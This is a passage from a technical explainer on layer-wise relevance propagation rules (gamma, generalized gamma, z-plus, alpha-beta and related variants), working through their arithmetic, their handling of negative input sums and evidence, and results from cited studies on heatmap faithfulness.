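| 1.9 | −0.1 | −29, 20, 10 |
| 2 | 0 | undefined |
| 2.1 | 0.1 | 31, −20, −10 |
| 10 | 8 | 1.375, −0.25, −0.125 |
| No upper limit (z-plus) | | 1, 0, 0 |

Software usually prevents division by exactly zero. Zennit, for example, adds a stabilizer to the denominator, 10⁻⁶ by default. But that is far too small to make much difference when the denominator is 0.001.

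A larger gamma moves the denominator past zero, but it then gives the inputs relevances with the wrong signs. Suppose the neuron has no activation function, so its activation is −2, and it feeds the output through a weight of −1. The output is 2, and so is the neuron's relevance. The three inputs contribute −1, +2 and +1 to the output, and the basic rule assigns them exactly these amounts. With γ = 10, they get 2.75, −0.5 and −0.25, so the only input that lowered the output is the only one with positive relevance.

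Z-plus goes further and gives that input the full relevance of 2. This also affects Zennit users, because Zennit implements z-plus as alpha1-beta0 so that it accepts negative inputs. The rule then correctly identifies the contributions that raised the input sum, but if a neuron's sum is negative, those contributions opposed the result.

The basic rule can also look wrong at such neurons. *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets* (2020) gives an example where the contributions are −3, +2, +1 and −1, which add up to −1. The basic rule's fractions are 3, −2, −1 and 1, so the input that lowered the sum most seems to support the output most. The paper proposes dividing by the sum of the absolute values instead, which gives about −0.43, 0.29, 0.14 and −0.14. This restores the signs, but conservation fails because the fractions now add up to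 −1/7 instead of 1.

Whether the original fractions are a mistake depends on the activation function. If the neuron's activation and relevance are both −1, multiplying the fractions by the relevance turns them back into −3, 2, 1 and −1. With a sigmoid, an input sum of −1 gives an activation of 0.27. If the relevance is also 0.27, the signs stay reversed and the complaint is justified. A rule that handles negative sums therefore needs an activation function that preserves the sign of the sum, as the leaky ReLU and the GELU do.

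### The generalized gamma rule

A better repair strengthens whichever contributions have the same sign as the neuron's input sum. The supplement to *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* gives this generalized gamma rule in full. Let z_k be the input sum of neuron k, including the bias as an extra input with an activation of 1. A plus sign keeps the positive part of a number and a minus sign keeps the negative part. If z_k is positive, neuron j receives

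R_j←k = [ a_j⁺(w_jk + γ·w_jk⁺) + a_j⁻(w_jk + γ·w_jk⁻) ] / Σ_i [ a_i⁺(w_ik + γ·w_ik⁺) + a_i⁻(w_ik + γ·w_ik⁻) ] · R_k

If z_k is negative, the two strengthened weights trade places:

R_j←k = [ a_j⁺(w_jk + γ·w_jk⁻) + a_j⁻(w_jk + γ·w_jk⁺) ] / Σ_i [ a_i⁺(w_ik + γ·w_ik⁻) + a_i⁻(w_ik + γ·w_ik⁺) ] · R_k

The relevance of neuron j is the sum of these amounts over all the neurons k that it feeds. The formulas look complicated because they separate the signs of activations and weights. A contribution is positive only when the activation and weight are both positive or both negative, and the first formula strengthens the products in these two cases. Its numerator is therefore a_j w_jk + γ·(a_j w_jk)⁺, the same as in the contribution-based rule. The second formula's numerator is a_j w_jk + γ·(a_j w_jk)⁻.

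This form also shows why the denominator can't be zero. If p_k and n_k include the bias, then z_k = p_k + n_k. In the first formula, z_k is positive and the denominator is z_k + γ·p_k, which is at least z_k because γ·p_k is never negative. In the second, z_k is negative and the denominator is z_k + γ·n_k, which is at most z_k. The denominator's absolute value is therefore at least |z_k| for any γ ≥ 0.

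The first example neuron has contributions of +2, +3 and −4, so the rule strengthens the first two, and the shares are the same as those given earlier for gamma on contributions. The second has contributions of +1, −2 and −1 and an input sum of −2, so the rule strengthens the negative ones. With γ = 1, the contributions become 1, −4 and −2, which add up to −5, and the shares are −0.2, 0.8 and 0.4. If the neuron's relevance is 2, as in the linear example, the inputs receive −0.4, 1.6 and 0.8, which have the same signs as their true contributions to the output.

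As gamma grows, the shares of the second neuron approach 0, 2/3 and 1/3, whereas z-plus gives 1, 0 and 0. The generalized rule approaches z-plus only at neurons with a positive input sum. At neurons with a negative sum, it approaches a rule that keeps only the negative contributions. Replacing Zennit's gamma rule with its z-plus rule in a GELU network therefore reverses which inputs get credit at every neuron with a negative sum and contributions of both signs, rather than just strengthening the gamma rule's effect.

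The generalized rule also keeps the limit on amplification. If c is the smaller of the two totals divided by the larger, the earlier formula for the amplification factor still applies. Because c is then at most 1, the factor stays below 1 + 2/γ whether the input sum is positive or negative. The contribution-based rule has no such limit once input sums can be negative.

The shares change abruptly at z_k = 0, where the rule switches between the two formulas. If the positive and negative totals are nearly equal and γ is 0.25, the positive contributions get about +5 and the negative ones about −4 when z_k is just above zero. Just below zero, the positive contributions get about −4 and the negative ones about +5. Bley and colleagues require an activation function that is zero when the input sum is zero. A neuron with z_k near zero therefore has an activation near zero and usually little relevance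 to divide, so the jump should do little harm.

GELU raises another difficulty because its output falls to about −0.17 at an input sum of about −0.75, then rises back toward zero as the sum decreases further. At an input sum of −2, another negative contribution makes the activation less negative, yet the rule counts it as support for the negative activation. This is defensible as an explanation of why the activation is negative, since the negative contributions pushed it below zero, but it doesn't describe how the neuron would react to a small change. Input sums this far below zero produce tiny activations, so the conflict probably matters little for most heatmaps.

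### Where the rule came from and how people use it

Bley and colleagues attribute the rule to Keyl, Bockmayr and colleagues (2022), in *Patient-level proteomic network prediction by explainable artificial intelligence*. The Zennit library credits Andéol and colleagues (2021), and an appendix to their paper, *Learning Domain Invariant Representations by Joint Wasserstein Distance Minimization*, appears to contain the first statement of the rule. The appendix presents it as an extension of the gamma rule to negative inputs and outputs that gives priority to contributions that agree with the neuron's output.

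Andéol and colleagues needed the rule for a convolutional network with leaky ReLUs. They first merged the batch-normalization layers into the neighboring convolutions, which doesn't change the network's output, and then used a gamma of 0.25 in layers 1 to 17 and zero in layers 18 to 35. A gamma of zero gives exactly gradient times input for both leaky and ordinary ReLUs, but not for GELUs, because a GELU's slope at a point differs from its output divided by its input.

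The extension has since become standard in some software. Zennit's older documentation lists only the simple gamma rule, but the current version uses the generalized one, which gives the same result when all inputs are positive. Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview* lists it as a separate rule for layers with leaky ReLUs, with the same default gamma of 0.25. In cancer research, *Decoding pan-cancer treatment outcomes using multimodal real-world data and explainable artificial intelligence* applies the rule to DeepSurv, a network that predicts survival.

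The rule can be computed with the same four steps as the simple version, but it needs two copies of each layer, one with strengthened positive weights and one with strengthened negative weights. For neurons with a positive sum, the program runs the positive activations through the first copy and the negative activations through the second. For neurons with a negative sum, it does the reverse. This takes four forward passes instead of the simple rule's one.

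Bley and colleagues provide some evidence that the rule works on signed inputs. They explained the uncertainty of networks trained on seven standardized tabular datasets, such as house prices and bicycle rentals. They scored the explanations with a version of pixel-flipping that tracks the uncertainty, in which lower is better. When they measured uncertainty as the disagreement within an ensemble of ten networks, LRP with a generalized gamma of 0.2 in every layer averaged 0.288, compared with 0.338 for gradient times input. LRP scored better on all seven datasets, though on one the scores were 0.409 and 0.410. When they measured uncertainty by randomly switching off neurons in a single network, the averages were 0.398 and 0.432, and gradient times input scored better on one dataset.

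This supports using some gamma on signed data, but it doesn't show whether the second formula works better than the simple or contribution-based rule, because the experiment didn't compare them. The hidden layers also used ReLUs, so negative activations occurred only at the inputs, and negative input sums mattered only at the output.

### Binder and colleagues' very large gammas

In their work on averages of heatmaps, Binder and colleagues used gammas of 100 and 1,000 with the contribution-based rule. Values so much larger than 0.25 make sense if the aim is to avoid small denominators. As explained earlier, their limit on the range of a pixel's relevance requires |n_k| < √γ·p_k at every neuron with some positive input, which keeps the denominator above (1 + γ − √γ)·p_k.

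With GELUs this condition becomes restrictive, but a larger gamma makes it easier to meet. The table gives the largest cancellation ratio that each gamma allows and the resulting limit on the range of a pixel's relevance after five layers. The last column gives a tighter limit, which follows from Maess and colleagues' formula for absolute totals.

| Gamma | Cancellation ratio must stay below | Limit after five layers | Tighter limit |
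|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 116 | 19 |
| 100 | 10 | 30 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 19 | 1.4 |

Binder and colleagues add that the required gamma depends on the scale of the activations. More exactly, it depends on the ratio between the two totals, which stays the same if all the activations are multiplied by 10. They also never checked whether their networks satisfied the condition, so the limit may not apply to all the pictures in their experiments.

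Too small a gamma visibly damages the heatmaps. In the 2026 supplement, Binder and colleagues show heatmaps of a tricycle image for the transformer Swin-V2-Tiny, using γ = 10 as an example of too low a value and γ = 1,000 as an appropriate one. Too low a gamma also made the heatmaps less faithful on all three of their networks in the same pixel-removal test where high values of beta did poorly. In a ReLU network, γ = 10 would already be close to z-plus. It probably fails in Swin-V2-Tiny because some neurons there have negative totals about 11 times as large as their positive ones, and a ratio of 11 makes the denominator zero when γ = 10.

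The same supplement tests a variant called lifted gamma, which Binder and colleagues describe as "autotuned", meaning that it adjusts gamma automatically. Given the condition above, it may do this by raising gamma until the negative totals are small enough. The ResNet-50 results are consistent with this, since a lifted gamma of 100 gives almost exactly the same figures as the alpha-beta rule with beta 0, which the contribution-based rule approaches as gamma grows.

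The table shows how fast averages over 25 copies with Gaussian noise settle. Each figure is the same kind of gradient-to-LRP ratio as in the earlier alpha-beta comparison, so a higher number favors LRP. The heatmaps are not normalized.

| Network | Gamma 100 | Gamma 1,000 | Lifted gamma 100 | Lifted gamma 1,000 | Beta 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1,141 | 1,297 | 1,549 |
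| ResNet-50 | 334 | 405 | 434 | 434 | 434 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | 642 | 926 | 20,413 | 20,508 | 10,757 |

On EfficientNet-V2-S, lifting raises the result for a gamma of 100 from 0.2 to 1,141. Much of this increase comes from tiny denominators, which make the heatmap's values enormous. When each average is scaled to length 1, the ratio rises only from 0.2 to 1.4, so lifting improves stability relative to the gradient by a factor of about seven. The normalized ratio rises from 0.2 to 2.1 on Swin-V2-Tiny, but only from 0.9 to 1.1 on ResNet-50. We would expect this pattern if negative input sums cause the problem, because ResNet-50 is the only one of the three built on ReLUs.

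The effect of taking more copies also suggests small denominators. Raising the number of copies from 25 to 100 roughly halves the scatter of an average of ordinary random values. It doesn't do so for an average of 1/x if x can fall on either side of zero, because each extra copy brings another chance of an enormous value. In that case, the ratio should drop by about half. For an unlifted gamma of 1,000, it falls from 0.9 to 0.4 on EfficientNet-V2-S under Gaussian noise, and from 389 to 197 on ResNet-50 under changes of brightness and color. With beta 0, whose shares are always between 0 and 1, the ratios barely change or rise slightly.

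Lifting doesn't remove this behavior everywhere. On EfficientNet-V2-S, the ratio for a lifted gamma of 100 still falls from 1,141 to 470 as the number of copies grows, and the normalized ratio falls from 1.4 to 0.6. With 100 copies, the gradient is therefore more stable than lifted gamma.

The unlifted figures also need caution because one of them changed greatly after the 2025 preprint. There, Binder and colleagues reported a ratio of 1,490 on EfficientNet-V2-S for the comparison that later gave 0.2. The corresponding figures for the other two networks changed much less, from 423 to 334 for ResNet-50 and from 851 to 642 for Swin-V2-Tiny. The ratio for beta 0 on EfficientNet-V2-S also changed only moderately, from 2,378 to 1,549, so the gradient can't account for most of the discrepancy. A few denominators near zero could cause such a large change, because their effect depends on details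 as small as the stabilizing constant. It is safe to conclude that an unlifted gamma is unreliable on EfficientNet-V2-S, and that neither 1,490 nor 0.2 is a good estimate of its stability.

### Why gamma values do not carry over

A gamma of 0.04 did best on VGG-16 by Maess and colleagues' combined score, 0.25 is a common default, and Binder and colleagues call 1,000 appropriate for Swin-V2-Tiny. These values are not three strengths of the same treatment. The next table shows the total relevance that goes to inputs with negative contributions for each unit of relevance the neuron receives.

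| Cancellation ratio and rule | Gamma 0.04 | Gamma 0.25 | Gamma 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6, either rule | −0.19 | −0.15 | −0.0002 |
| 5/6, either rule | −4.03 | −2 | −0.0008 |
| 3, contribution-based rule | +1.53 | +1.71 | −0.003 |
| 3, generalized rule | +1.47 | +1.36 | +1.0003 |

In the first two rows the input sum is positive, so the two rules agree. The small gammas differ mainly where cancellation is strong, and a gamma of 1,000 is practically z-plus. With a cancellation ratio of 3, the two rules move in opposite directions. Under the contribution-based rule, the small gammas amplify relevance but keep the correct signs, while a gamma of 1,000 suppresses the amplification by assigning relevance to the wrong inputs, a trade-off that the generalized rule doesn't have.

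The values vary widely even among users of the generalized rule. Bley and colleagues used 0.2 in every layer of their networks for tabular data, but 0.1 in the convolutional layers and 0.01 in the dense layers of VGG-16 networks that classified faces.

A gamma value is hard to interpret without knowing the version of the rule, the layers that use it and the typical cancellation in those layers. The amplification factor, which is the absolute relevance a neuron passes down for each unit it receives, is easier to compare. At a neuron with a cancellation ratio of 5/6, the factor is about 9 for a gamma of 0.04, 5 for a gamma of 0.25 and 1 for a gamma of 1,000. By measuring this factor in each layer, someone could choose a gamma for a new network that has about the same effect as the gamma used in the old one.

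## What is lost when negative evidence is weakened

Rules that favor positive contributions remove noise from a heatmap, but they also weaken or remove negative relevance, which is usually shown in blue. The loss is small if the blue pixels were mostly noise, and larger if they carried information about the network.

### What a blue pixel means

Negative relevance on a single pixel is often not evidence against the class, though people usually read it that way. Suppose an edge detector has weights of +1 and −1 and receives a bright pixel of value 10 and a darker one of value 4. Its activation is 6, and if its relevance is also 6, the basic rule gives the pixels 10 and −4. The darker pixel is as much a part of the edge as the bright one, but its negative relevance makes it blue in the heatmap. The −4 means only that the neuron would have responded more strongly if the darker pixel had been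 completely black.

Signs also multiply from layer to layer, so a pixel can support a class by inhibiting a neuron that counts against that class. With non-negative activations, a path from the output to a pixel is positive if it crosses an even number of negative weights and negative otherwise. The pixel's relevance is the sum over all its paths, so large positive and negative contributions can cancel to a score near zero.

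*Playing the Network Backward* describes relevance propagation as a game in which two players move from the explained output toward the pixels. The current player keeps the turn after crossing a positive weight and passes it to the opponent after crossing a negative one. In the version that yields the alpha-beta rule, the path at each active neuron follows either the positive or the negative contributions, with equal probability. The player then picks one of those inputs at random, in proportion to the size of its contribution. The paper proves that these choices form an equilibrium when the game rewards the players for keeping their choices varied. A pixel's relevance is the output multiplied by the difference between the weighted visits on the first player's turn and those on the opponent's.

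A path's weight is multiplied by alpha at each positive step and by beta at each negative step, where the path changes sign. The table shows the total weight of all paths through five layers under alpha2-beta1, assuming every neuron has contributions of both signs and no bias.

| Negative weights on the path | Total weight of such paths | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | + |
| 1 | 80 | − |
| 2 | 80 | + |
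| 3 | 40 | − |
| 4 | 10 | + |
| 5 | 1 | − |

The totals are +122 and −121. Only 32 of the 122 positive units come from paths without negative weights. Setting beta to zero leaves only these paths, so z-plus also discards positive evidence that passes through two or four negative weights. For example, stripes might weaken a "plain coat" neuron that lowers the zebra score. The basic rule can credit the stripes for this as long as that neuron stays active, but z-plus can't.

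The game provides a derivation of the general alpha-beta rule, whereas deep Taylor decomposition had provided one only for alpha1-beta0. The game doesn't determine which beta to use, and the paper acknowledges that a network's architecture is compatible with more than one game.

Some information seems to disappear when the visits are added up. After the experimenters randomized all the weights of a vision transformer, its distribution over paths differed from the original about as much as the distributions of two unrelated random networks differ from each other, but the alpha2-beta1 heatmaps still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals. Showing each player's visits in a separate map would preserve some of the information lost in the sum.

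### A forecast with a sign

In image classification, a viewer can often ignore the blue pixels, which mark negative relevance. In a forecast of temperature change, an input that pushes the value down matters as much as one that pushes it up. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* tested this on the Lorenz-63 system, whose equations are known exactly. It used them to derive a physical counterpart for each kind of explanation. For gradient times input and LRP, the counterpart is each variable's current value multiplied by the exact derivative of the future state with respect to that variable.

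After the study excluded the smallest quarter of the entries, explanations agreed with their counterparts on the sign of 90 to 100% of the rest. Score magnitudes correlated at 0.86 to 0.99, but that range excludes alpha1-beta0, which presumably did worse.

The study gives more precise figures for how closely each LRP rule followed gradient times input at 500 states of the system.

| Rule | Correlation, signs included | Correlation, signs ignored |
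|---|---|---|
| ε-rule | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Gamma rule | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Alpha1-beta0 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

These correlations compare one explanation of the network with another, so they don't measure agreement with the physics. The ε-rule's high value is unsurprising, because the rule is nearly gradient times input in a ReLU network. The gap between gamma and alpha1-beta0 is more informative, because both rules replaced the ε-rule in a single layer and only alpha1-beta0 changed the result much. The study did not test alpha2-beta1.

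Both rules shifted importance toward states with a low value of z, one of the three variables. The study advises against alpha1-beta0 for signed targets but finds it more reasonable for a network that estimates radar reflectivity, because that output is never negative and its users care mostly about extreme values.

By contrast, the 2019 study of Alzheimer's disease by Böhle and colleagues, discussed in the section on the alpha-beta rule, suggested a lower beta, which suits the question of where the network found signs of disease. But healthy tissue can also lower the disease score. A doctor who wants to know why the network was undecided about a patient needs that evidence too, and the heatmap leaves it out when beta is zero.

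### Planted signals in graph networks

*Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues, 2026) compares four LRP rules on data with a known answer. A graph neural network takes a set of linked nodes as input and passes information between neighboring nodes. Here the nodes stood for genes, and the experimenters planted a signal in some of them.

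Three of the signals covered several nodes: a hub and its direct neighbors, a pathway in which a whole section of the graph was raised, and a cascade that grew stronger from its root outward. The networks classified all these test cases correctly.

| Measure, signals covering several nodes | ε-rule and gamma rule | Alpha-beta rule and z-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring node is part of the signal | 100% | about 60 to 64% |
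| Share of relevance on signal nodes | about 93 to 98% | about 55 to 67% |

In a fourth task, a single node determined the label, and no rule found it reliably. The rules ranked this node first in about 27 to 33% of cases and gave it only 17 to 23% of the relevance. The network reached just 80% accuracy on this task, so some of the failure may be due to the network.

The gamma rule also favors positive contributions, and it did as well as the ε-rule, so a mild preference for positive contributions can't explain the poor results of alpha-beta and z-plus. Both of those rules use a separate total for each sign, so the shares of relevance they assign don't depend on how much the positive and negative contributions cancel.

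The experiment gives less information about negative relevance. When Higgins and colleagues counted absolute relevance in a separate comparison, the ε-rule placed 72% of it on the pathway and 77% on the cascade. The 93 to 98% in the rule comparison probably includes only positive relevance. If so, a rule could scatter negative relevance over the rest of the graph without lowering its score.

### The absolute-magnitude rule

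*Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the same separate totals. Its example is a small network with two inputs, both equal to 1. The inputs contribute +2 and −1 to the first hidden neuron and −5 and +6 to the second. Both neurons have an activation of 1, and the output is their sum, 2.

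Z-plus gives each input a relevance of 1, although the second input's positive contribution is three times as large as the first's. The absolute-magnitude rule keeps only the positive contributions, as z-plus does, but divides them by the absolute value of the neuron's input sum:

R_j = Σ_k [ (a_j w_jk)⁺ / ( |Σ_i a_i w_ik| + ε ) ] · R_k

The inputs then get 2 and 6. When a neuron's input sum is positive, these are the same positive shares that the basic rule gives, with the negative shares deleted.

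| Rule | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | −3 | 5 | 2 |
| Gamma 0.25 | −0.33 | 2.33 | 2 |
| Gamma 1 | 0.62 | 1.38 | 2 |
| Alpha2-beta1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Z-plus | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Absolute magnitude | 2 | 6 | 8 |

Setting the first input to zero raises the output from 2 to 6, so this input lowers the output. Only the basic rule and the smaller gamma give it a negative score. Once gamma exceeds about 0.36, the input's score turns positive, and a viewer of the heatmap would think the input supports the output. Even the basic rule's scores don't predict the effect of removing an input. Setting the second input to zero leaves the output at 2, because the first hidden neuron gains as much as the second loses.

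The absolute-magnitude rule doesn't keep negative evidence inside the network, and it doesn't conserve relevance. The negative values in its heatmaps come from the starting relevance, which Vukadin and colleagues set to 1 for the explained class and −1/N for every other class, where N is the number of classes. Blue then marks pixels that support the other classes more than the explained one, which is close to what contrastive LRP computes.

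The methods' scores come from a new measure that multiplies two parts. The first is based on whether a heatmap marks influential areas and changes in step with the output when parts of the picture are removed. The second is based on whether relevance in a mosaic of four pictures falls on the picture of the explained class.

| Method, ImageNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute magnitude | 0.272 | 0.272 |
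| Contrastive LRP | 0.12 | 0.283 |
| Alpha2-beta1 | 0.006 | not tested |
| Alpha1-beta0 | 0.001 | not tested |
| ε-rule | 0.001 | not tested |

The difference on ResNet-50 was not statistically significant. The older rules score low mostly because of the mosaics, where a heatmap that ignores the class can't score well. The measure also uses only the positive part of each heatmap, so the results support contrasting classes but don't show whether negative relevance is useful.

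Another of their tests addresses this more directly. They removed pixels in order, starting with the least relevant, replaced them with values estimated from neighboring pixels, and measured VGG-16's performance. If the ranking kept the signs, they removed the most negative pixels first, and removing true counter-evidence should not hurt performance. Performance was 0.678 for the ε-rule, 0.762 for alpha1-beta0 and 0.776 for alpha2-beta1, compared with 0.587 for a random ranking.

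Many of the pixels that the ε-rule marked as most negative were therefore probably useful to the network, as the darker side of an edge would be. The small lead of alpha2-beta1 over alpha1-beta0 is consistent with a moderate amount of negative relevance being informative. Ordinary pixel-flipping can't test this because it usually stops long before reaching the negative pixels.

### Splitting the network in two

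In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho separate the signs before propagating any relevance. They replace each layer's weights W with two non-negative sets, W⁺ and W⁻, whose difference is W. Each neuron then holds two numbers, a⁺ and a⁻, whose difference is its original activation. For each layer, the network computes

z⁺ = W⁺a⁺ + W⁻a⁻ and z⁻ = W⁻a⁺ + W⁺a⁻

and then sets the new values to max(z⁺, z⁻) and z⁻. The difference between these two is z⁺ − z⁻ if that is positive and zero otherwise, just as in a ReLU.

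The example neuron with contributions of +4, +2 and −5 becomes the pair 6 and 5. If the −5 were −7, the pair would be 7 and 7. The original neuron would then be inactive, but the pair would still hold information about its inputs.

With no negative weights, the basic rule equals z-plus, and positive and negative evidence cancel at the output instead. The two-input network above has a positive output of 8 and a negative output of 6. Explaining the positive output assigns the two inputs relevances of 2 and 6, and explaining the negative output assigns them 5 and 1. Subtracting the second explanation from the first gives −3 and 5, the same relevances the basic rule produces.

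So the split keeps both signs and avoids noise only while the two explanations stay separate. In a deep network, they are also hard to tell apart. Without stabilization, activations in the late layers of split VGG-16 reach about 10¹⁸, while the original network's class scores are around 10. An explanation of the positive output therefore describes almost only what the two streams share. The paper notes that the two streams' gradients look very similar.

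To keep the numbers manageable, the program multiplies all activations by 0.1 whenever one exceeds 10 in absolute value and corrects the difference between the streams. The published results for this form of LRP use the positive stream's relevance at an intermediate layer. The figures below come from 566 ImageNet pictures with outlined objects. The layer numbering includes activation and pooling steps. Higher pixel-flipping values are better here.

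| Method, VGG-16 | Pointing game | Localization | Pixel-flipping, first 20% | Sensitivity to the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split network, layer 26 | 87.1% | 0.588 | 1.473 | 0.282 |
| Split network, layer 7 | 85.7% | 0.092 | 2.290 | 0.865 |
| Gamma 0.25, first layer | 68.0% | 0.615 | 1.918 | 0.519 |
| Gamma 0.25, layer 14 | 61.1% | 0.577 | 2.255 | 0.491 |
| Random scores | 45.8% | 0.425 | 1.585 | |

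The split network's point of highest relevance falls on the object much more often than gamma's, but gamma places slightly more of its total relevance there. At layer 26, the split heatmaps are the most stable but do worse than random scores at pixel-flipping. Random removal is a strong baseline in this test because scattered holes damage a picture more than one compact hole does, but gamma still beats it. On ResNet-18, gamma does better on all of these measures, with 85.2% against 58.7% in the pointing game.

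The heatmaps also hardly depend on the last layers. After Zimmermann and Loho randomized the last three layers of VGG-16, the rank correlation between the old and new heatmaps was at least 0.999. They attribute this to the explosive growth of values in a network without negative weights. The heatmaps from their gradient-based methods, which subtract part of this growth in the backward pass, changed much more.

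A smaller experiment in the paper shows negative evidence more clearly. It used networks trained on handwritten digits, each computing the difference between two parts with mostly non-negative weights. The second part received an inverted copy of the image. The first part's gradient marked strokes that were present, and the second part's marked places where a stroke was missing. The empty center of a 0 is a reason to call it a 0, and this structure kept that reason visible. The fully connected version classified 98.58% of the test digits correctly, compared with 98.39% for an ordinary network. The convolutional version lost about one percentage point of accuracy.

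### Which tasks need the negative evidence

Weakening negative evidence does little harm when users want to know which part of a picture supports a class that is clearly present. It also does little harm when the output is a non-negative amount and users mainly want to know what made it large.

If a temperature forecast is only slightly above average, a rule that drops the inputs pushing it down gives a false account of why. The ε-rule or a small gamma is safer for signed forecasts like this one.

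Explaining close decisions and missed detections also requires negative evidence. If a network gives a low tumor score to a scan that contains a tumor, the reader needs to know what lowered the score, but a z-plus heatmap shows only the little that raised it. An audit for shortcuts can likewise miss a watermark that suppresses a class, because that class's z-plus heatmap won't show the watermark as negative evidence, however strongly the network relies on it.

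In these cases, a user can check a blue region by covering it and running the network again. If the score rises, the region was lowering it. This check works better on whole regions than on single pixels, which may be blue only because they form the dark side of an edge.
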